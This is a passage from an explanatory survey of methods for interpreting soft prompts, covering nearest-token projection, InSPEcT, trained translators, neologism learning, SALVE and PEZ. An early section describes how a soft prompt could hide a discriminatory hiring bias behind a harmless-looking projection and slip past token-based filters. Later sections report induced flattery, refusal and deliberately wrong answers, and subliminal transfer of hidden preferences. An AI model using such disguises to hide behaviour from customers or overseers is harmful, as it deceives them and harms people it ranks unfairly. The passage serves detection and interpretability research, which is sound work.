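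Searching for a soft prompt that does the task and also projects to fluent text has the opposite problem. Khashabi and colleagues point out that, because of waywardness, a soft prompt can be effective and project to readable text that has nothing to do with the task. For example, the search could return a soft prompt that grades film reviews but projects to a well-written sentence about C++ code.

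### Harmless text as a cover

Someone could also exploit this. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. To reassure customers, the company shows them the nearest tokens, which read as a fair description of the task, but the vectors make the model rank members of a minority group lower. Customers who test the prompt on a few applications might not notice, particularly if none of the applicants belong to that group.

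The original experiments needed a special penalty to keep a prompt near a chosen text, but the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller may not need one. If most vectors still have their starting token as the nearest one after ordinary training, a seller could probably disguise a harmful prompt by starting from the embeddings of a harmless sentence and training on harmful examples. None of these studies tested this, but it would take no more skill than ordinary prompt tuning.

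It could also happen by accident. Developers often start a safety soft prompt from the embeddings of a written safety instruction. Zheng and colleagues did this, and one of their ordinary soft prompts made Llama 2 Chat much more vulnerable to a jailbreak. They did not report its nearest tokens, but these may well still have spelled out most of the safety instruction.

The same weakness affects any service that accepts embeddings from its users. A filter that converts embeddings to their nearest tokens and checks the resulting text would have found no difference between Saglam and Kalogerias's original and altered requests, although the model answered them differently.

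Customers who receive a soft prompt with a readable projection can guard against a misleading projection by running its text as an ordinary prompt in place of the vectors. If the text works as well as the soft prompt, they can use it instead, and then what they read is what the model receives. If it works worse, the vectors contain something the text leaves out, and the customers need to test the soft prompt's behaviour directly or interpret it another way.

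## Other ways to find out what a soft prompt encodes

Researchers have also tried to interpret soft prompts by getting the model to describe them, training a separate translator, or restricting training so that the prompts stay readable. The results can mislead because a description may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

A description of a soft prompt can sound right, reproduce the soft prompt's behaviour when used as a text prompt, or identify what the model uses internally. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. Suppose a soft prompt makes a model label film reviews as positive or negative, and a method describes it as "Judge the sentiment of the review". This description sounds right, but a model given it as a text prompt might write a paragraph instead of a label. The soft prompt's vectors might also work by making the model react to any pleasant word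 near the end of the input, even one that has nothing to do with the film.

### Copying the prompt into a request for a description

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model itself to interpret soft prompts. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the soft prompt, and InSPEcT records the residual stream at each of the prompt's $n$ positions at a chosen layer. The second run uses a text prompt that lists several unrelated classification tasks, each with a description and labels, and ends with $n$ placeholder tokens. InSPEcT replaces the residual stream at the placeholders with the recorded vectors, again at a chosen layer. The model then continues the text, and if it treats the soft prompt as a task description, it should write that description in the format of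 the examples.

Unlike nearest-token projection, this method interprets the vectors together and can produce a description of any length. The researchers tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors, trained for sentiment, news topics and subjectivity. They counted how many of the task's labels appeared in each description and measured its word overlap with eight to ten reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training, and longer soft prompts produced better descriptions. The researchers excluded another task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, because both the soft prompts and their descriptions were poor.

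These scores only test whether a description sounds right, and the label count is a fairly easy test. A soft prompt for classification has to make the label words likely, so they may appear in the output even if the model has not inferred the task. One description of a news prompt was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?". Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions, when used as prompts, do not necessarily make the model produce the labels.

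Another experiment comes closer to showing which features the model uses. In the SNLI dataset, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words, such as negations, correlate with particular answers, so a model can guess without comparing the sentences. The researchers trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, saved them at eight points in training and used InSPEcT to ask which features the task depends on. Words with a known misleading correlation appeared in the output more often than with untrained prompts, while common words and random words appeared slightly less often.

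They then checked whether the soft prompts made the model rely on these words. If "follows" is the correct answer for 65% of the examples containing "outside" and the model gives that answer for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points. Bias was generally positive when the InSPEcT output contained the word and close to zero when it did not.

The difference was highly significant ($p\approx3\times10^{-11}$), but the p-value probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because many of the saved prompts come from the same training runs. Training could also increase both the bias and the use of these words without one explaining the other. To test this, Ramati and colleagues suggest editing a description, converting it back into a soft prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

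### A trained translator

InSPEcT is sensitive to the choice of layers. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* describes a search through all 1,024 pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, most of which gave nonsense. The search took about 25 minutes per task on a data-centre GPU.

The researchers instead trained a translator, a copy of the same Llama model with a LoRA adapter, which takes the 20 vectors of a soft prompt as input and writes a description. Every training example requires a finished soft prompt, so they first had to train thousands of soft prompts on two collections of tasks. The first collection has 5,500 artificial classification tasks, each with five related labels and 500 sentences written by another language model, and the translator learns to list the labels. The second has 635 varied language tasks from a public dataset, and the translator learns to write each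 task's original instruction. The researchers held back 96 of these 635 tasks for testing and added ten paraphrases of each training instruction.

On new label sets, the translator produced 80% of the correct labels, while InSPEcT produced none. For a soft prompt that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator listed all five instruments but also the harp, cello and banjo. Its descriptions of the varied tasks were less accurate. Their word overlap with the true instructions was 0.24, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. One task was to decide whether one statement could be the result of another. The translator gave the two possible answers correctly, "plausible" and "not plausible", but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. This description is fluent and specific, so someone who didn't know the task would have no reason to doubt it.

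To test whether the descriptions reproduced the behaviour, the researchers used them as text prompts for the original model. They sampled ten descriptions per task, kept the one that did best on the training examples and measured how closely the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored 0.70 and the descriptions 0.22. Without this selection, the descriptions scored 0.18.

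The 32% includes whatever score the model would get from a prompt with no information about the task, so it is more useful to compare the translations with such a prompt. In that comparison, 84% of the translations did at least as well as the uninformative prompt, versus 47% for InSPEcT.

Most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.70 probably comes from something other than translation errors. The original instructions scored only 0.24 on the tasks used for training, so even a perfect translation into an instruction of this kind would lose most of the soft prompt's performance. Soft prompts also capture the exact format and conventions of a dataset's answers, and matching these raises the overlap score.

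The training targets also limit what a translation can reveal about the model's internals. The researchers point out that the translator learns what a task is but not how the soft prompt gets the model to solve it. Even if a sentiment prompt worked by making the model react to any pleasant word, the training target would still be an instruction to classify sentiment. A translator trained this way would probably also miss a hidden side effect, such as making the model rank some job applicants lower, because its training descriptions don't mention such effects.

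The paper disputes the link between task accuracy and good descriptions. One soft prompt, for the labels pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, was only 41% accurate, yet the translator listed all five. The researchers suggest that the prompt may contain the right instructions but the model fails to carry them out. A simpler explanation is that the labels overlap so much that no classifier could do well. With five labels, 41% is about twice the accuracy of guessing, so the soft prompt had clearly learned something for the translator to describe.

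### Asking the model to define a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a soft prompt of one vector to act as a new word in an ordinary sentence. The user adds a request to their question, such as for a "~flattery answer", where "~flattery" stands for the trained vector. Training changes nothing else in the model, so the researchers could then ask the model what the word means.

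One study trained words for seven behaviours on Gemma 3 4B. For each behaviour, a stronger model was given an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and answered 700 questions three times each. Training made Gemma more likely to produce these answers, both in absolute terms and relative to its usual answers.

The researchers asked Gemma to define the trained word in two ways. It listed synonyms, and it answered a questionnaire of twelve requests, such as to describe what these answers are like. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the questionnaire replies into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the trained word with each synonym or instruction, a test they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training answers.

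| Behaviour | Trained word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The trained words gave strong control over everything except long answers. On five AxBench concepts they scored 1.54 to 1.91 out of 2, close to the 1.72 to 1.92 scored by prompts that spelled out the concept. Using two words in one sentence worked less well, at 52% on the table's scale, but the score rose to 76% when training included more varied sentences.

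The long definitions did nearly as well on average, but they are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than their scores suggest. The answers Gemini read showed the behaviour, so it could infer the instruction from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that produces "like". It seems to have happened with flattery too. In one reply, Gemma wrongly described flattery answers as almost robotic and overly formal. But it gave the user many compliments when it listed synonyms, and Gemini wrote an instruction to open with a warm compliment.

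A text can also get a high plug-in score without producing the same behaviour as the trained word, because the test measures only how much of a trait appears. The training data for wrong answers contained factual errors and flawed reasoning, but the long definition was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are even more wrong.

The synonyms partly reflect the words that training started from. Each vector began as the embedding of either "accurate" or "single", which the researchers chose as neutral words. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that produces "like", they included "solitary", "lone" and "single". A starting word can affect answers even without training, since asking for an "accurate" answer gave 27% of the shortening. But the starting word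 does not explain every synonym, because the long-answer word also began as "accurate" and Gemma's synonyms for it included "extensive" and "lengthy".

Some synonyms look wrong to people but still work, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the learned word for one-sentence answers, its output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and suggested "lack". Asking for a "lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Another suggested synonym, "record", left answer length unchanged, so an odd noun alone is not enough to shorten answers.

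"Lack" partly reproduces the behaviour without sounding like a description of it, the opposite of the plot-hole description. It is unclear whether this is evidence of how the trained vector works. Gemini was never given that vector, so the word must have its own association with brevity in both models, and it may produce the same behaviour in Gemma through a different mechanism.

### Searching for text that fits the training data

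The methods described so far accept whatever description the model produces. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) added a search that tests descriptions as they are being written, and applied it to data whose right answer was known.

In their main experiment, a Qwen2.5 7B model had a system prompt telling it to love an animal, such as cats, and continued sequences of numbers. The resulting 10,000 examples contain only numbers, but training another model on data like this can pass on the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. If $s^\star$ is the hidden system prompt and $s$ is any other text, the average loss on such data with $s$ as the system prompt is

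$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, which does not depend on $s$. The divergence is zero when $s=s^\star$ and, under mild conditions, positive for every other text. In theory, then, the hidden prompt is the text that best fits the numbers.

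Their method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the numbers, placed where the system prompt would go. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model generates 64 possible first sentences, and SALVE tests each one as a real system prompt by measuring the loss on 256 training examples. It keeps the four with the lowest loss, generates 16 continuations of each, and repeats the process for up to 12 sentences.

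The table shows results for four animals, with five runs each. LARGO also has the model repeat the soft prompt, but restarts training from the reply instead of searching. GBDA uses gradients to search for tokens directly.

| System prompt | Loss on numbers | Model names the animal as its favourite | Prompts that mention the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| Hidden prompt | 0.410 | 98% | – |
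| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

This is the most convincing of these tests because the researchers could compare the description with the true prompt as well as test its effect. Sampling many descriptions mattered more here than the search. Choosing the best of an equal number of complete descriptions also gave 18 out of 20, though the search helped more on harder data.

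The GBDA result shows that a text can reproduce one behaviour and miss another. GBDA's prompts were gibberish, but they closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the hidden prompt, not far below SALVE's 76%. However, only the SALVE prompts made the model prefer the animal. A developer who tests a description of a safety prompt only on the requests used in training could miss a similar difference.

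SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that mentioned the animal but rejected it because a more generic text fitted the numbers better. Some descriptions also contained invented details. One OLMo model recovered a prompt to give compliments and avoid negative remarks from preference data selected to make models flatter users, but added that it was judgmental about carbs. Hu and colleagues warn that descriptions may reflect the model's own biases.

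The search also describes the dataset better than it describes the soft prompt, because it uses the soft prompt only to help suggest sentences and the training data to choose among them. If a soft prompt had picked up an unusual behaviour by chance, the search could easily discard the sentence that mentioned it. A developer with a soft prompt from an unknown source would not have its training data, but could score each sentence by how well it reproduces the soft prompt's own answers.

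### Checking that the description came from the soft prompt

A good description may come more from the method used to produce it than from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a rare control for this. The researchers had a vision-language model describe the objects in its training images with a trained soft prompt in place, then summarised the descriptions into one written instruction. With that instruction and no soft prompt, the model averaged 12.5 out of 100 for finding objects in 20 collections of images. The same procedure without a soft prompt at any stage scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added 0.3 points on average. It raised the score on ten collections and lowered it on the other ten.

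Without the control, the 12.5 would have looked like evidence that the model had described its soft prompt, especially since it matched the result of a method built to search for good written prompts. InSPEcT and the translator were tested against generic prompts or untrained vectors, which partly addresses this problem. For the long definitions of new words, the researchers also gave Gemini the answers Gemma produced to the same questions without the word, but they report no score for an instruction written from those answers alone.

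How well a model describes a soft prompt also depends on the context of the request. In the same paper's arithmetic experiment, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek when asked about its soft prompts on their own. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the operation correctly, such as adding 53 and 93. Comparing addition and multiplication prompts serves as a control, because the model could not infer which operation to name from the numbers alone. However, the model can misdescribe a soft prompt that works well. It misdescribed the prompt for adding one-digit numbers more often than any other, as a task of continuing a sequence, although that prompt gave exactly the right answer 96% of the time.

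*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related problem for methods in which one model describes another's internal activations. The describing model may be answering from the original input text or from its own general knowledge. In one test, predictions based only on text reconstructed from the activations were competitive with the usual method. A soft prompt has no original text to reconstruct, but the describing model can still add details from its general knowledge. For example, it could turn two label words into a full and plausible task. One check is to use a soft prompt for a task whose arbitrary rules the describing model could not guess.

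### Training the prompt to stay readable

A developer can train a prompt made of real tokens instead of explaining a finished soft prompt. The text is then the prompt itself, so it reproduces the behaviour exactly, but people may not be able to understand it.

Patel and colleagues tried this with an existing projected-gradient method called PEZ. If the software replaced a vector with its nearest token after every small step of gradient descent, most steps would be undone and the prompt would never change. PEZ avoids this by storing a continuous vector $P$ but measuring the loss at its nearest token:

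$$P\leftarrow P-\alpha\,\nabla L\big(\mathrm{proj}(P)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}(P)$ is the nearest token's embedding and $\alpha$ is the step size. Small steps add up in the stored vector until the prompt switches to another token. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and the stored vector is 0.4. The nearest token is 0, so the software computes the gradient at 0. If the gradient is −0.6 and the step size is 0.1, the stored vector moves to 0.46 and then to 0.52, where the nearest token becomes 1.

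To make the words readable, Patel and colleagues planned to add a penalty for text that GPT-2 XL finds unlikely,

$$J(P)=L\big(\mathrm{proj}(P)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{PPL}\big(\mathrm{proj}(P)\big),$$

where PPL is perplexity and $\lambda$ sets the weight on readability. They never got that far. On yes-or-no questions, PEZ alone did no better than no prompt. They therefore measured the trade-off with RLPrompt, the reinforcement-learning program that had found "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly".

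In classifying film reviews, giving readability a small weight lowered accuracy from 78% to 69% with fifteen tokens, about as large a drop as with five. The fifteen-token prompt was mostly the words "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated, since repetitive text has low perplexity. When readability was the only goal, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In rewriting reviews in a different style, adding the readability goal lowered the score for preserving content by only about 10%. Individual words became easier to recognise, but the prompts still made little sense.

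Patel and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but they tested only a small GPT-2 model, and later results from Hu and colleagues suggest that the search method is part of the cause. Methods that swap or adjust individual tokens showed the same trade-off on the number data. SALVE, which has the model write whole sentences, found prompts that fitted the data better than any of the token searches and were slightly more predictable than the hidden prompt. A good readable prompt was certain to exist for that task, because a person wrote one to create the data. A soft prompt trained on ordinary data may have no short, readable equivalent.

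### Explaining a vector as a combination of tokens

Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, explained each vector as a weighted sum of many token embeddings instead of matching it to a single token. A vector might be mostly "drama", for example, with some "quality" and "things".

Such a sum nearly always exists, but it isn't unique, which makes it hard to tell which words the vector encodes. BERT, the model they used, has about 30,500 tokens but only 768 numbers in each embedding, so a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, in two dimensions, with tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (2, 1) is exactly twice the first plus the second, but also exactly the first plus the third.

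To choose among them, Ju and colleagues limited the vocabulary to the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data, required positive weights and minimised

$$\lVert r^{\top}E-p\rVert+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1v\sum_{t=1}^{v} r_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(p,x)\,\big\|\,M(E_t,x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the soft prompt vector, $E$ is the table of $v$ token embeddings, $r$ is the weights and $M$ is the model's output for input $x$. One part of the loss keeps the weighted sum of embeddings close to $p$. The other, with $\gamma=0.09$, favours tokens that have a similar effect to $p$ when they replace it.

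The table shows accuracy when the weighted sum replaces the original vectors in BERT. Each soft prompt has three vectors, trained on 100 examples per label.

| Vectors in the prompt | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | Amazon reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original soft prompt | 78.4% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 86.5% |
| Nearest tokens | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Weighted sums | 75.2% | 66.8% | 69.7% | 74.2% |

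The sums reproduce much of the behaviour, but nobody could use their 1,500 weights as a written instruction. The method may also be finding another prompt for the same task instead of decomposing the original. On SST-2, the sums were hardly closer to the original vectors than the nearest tokens were, with average squared distances of 0.0025 for the sums and 0.0026 for the tokens. Sums that the researchers trained directly on the task, with no soft prompt to explain, did about as well or better.

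Ju and colleagues also applied their method to text prompts whose tokens they knew. In three prompts of three tokens each, six of the nine correct tokens received more than 20% of the weight. For two of the others, "exactly" and "drama", most of the weight went to the near-synonyms "completely" and "film". The last, "cat", which had no bearing on film reviews, got 1.3% among a jumble of other words. So the method works better for words that help with the task.

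Their final experiment comes closest to testing what the model uses. The explanation of the SST-2 prompt included "taste", "quality" and "something", which have little to do with films. If the soft prompt makes the model respond to remarks about any subject, adding an irrelevant remark should change the predicted label. The researchers added "The food tastes delicious" to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%. For a soft prompt trained on the full dataset, it fell from 87% to 2.5%, so the predicted label almost always matched the remark about food instead of the film review.

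This prediction came from the explanation and proved correct, but the test included no comparison with an added sentence that avoided the listed words, such as one about lovely weather. The soft prompt's first vector came immediately after the added sentence, so the model may have given most weight to the last opinion in the input, whatever its wording. The largest drop also came from the soft prompt trained on the full dataset, while the published explanation was for one trained on 100 examples per label.

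A stronger test would remove the direction that represents taste from the model's residual stream. If the soft prompt works by making the model respond to words about taste, this should restore accuracy on the altered reviews, while removing an unrelated direction of the same size should not.
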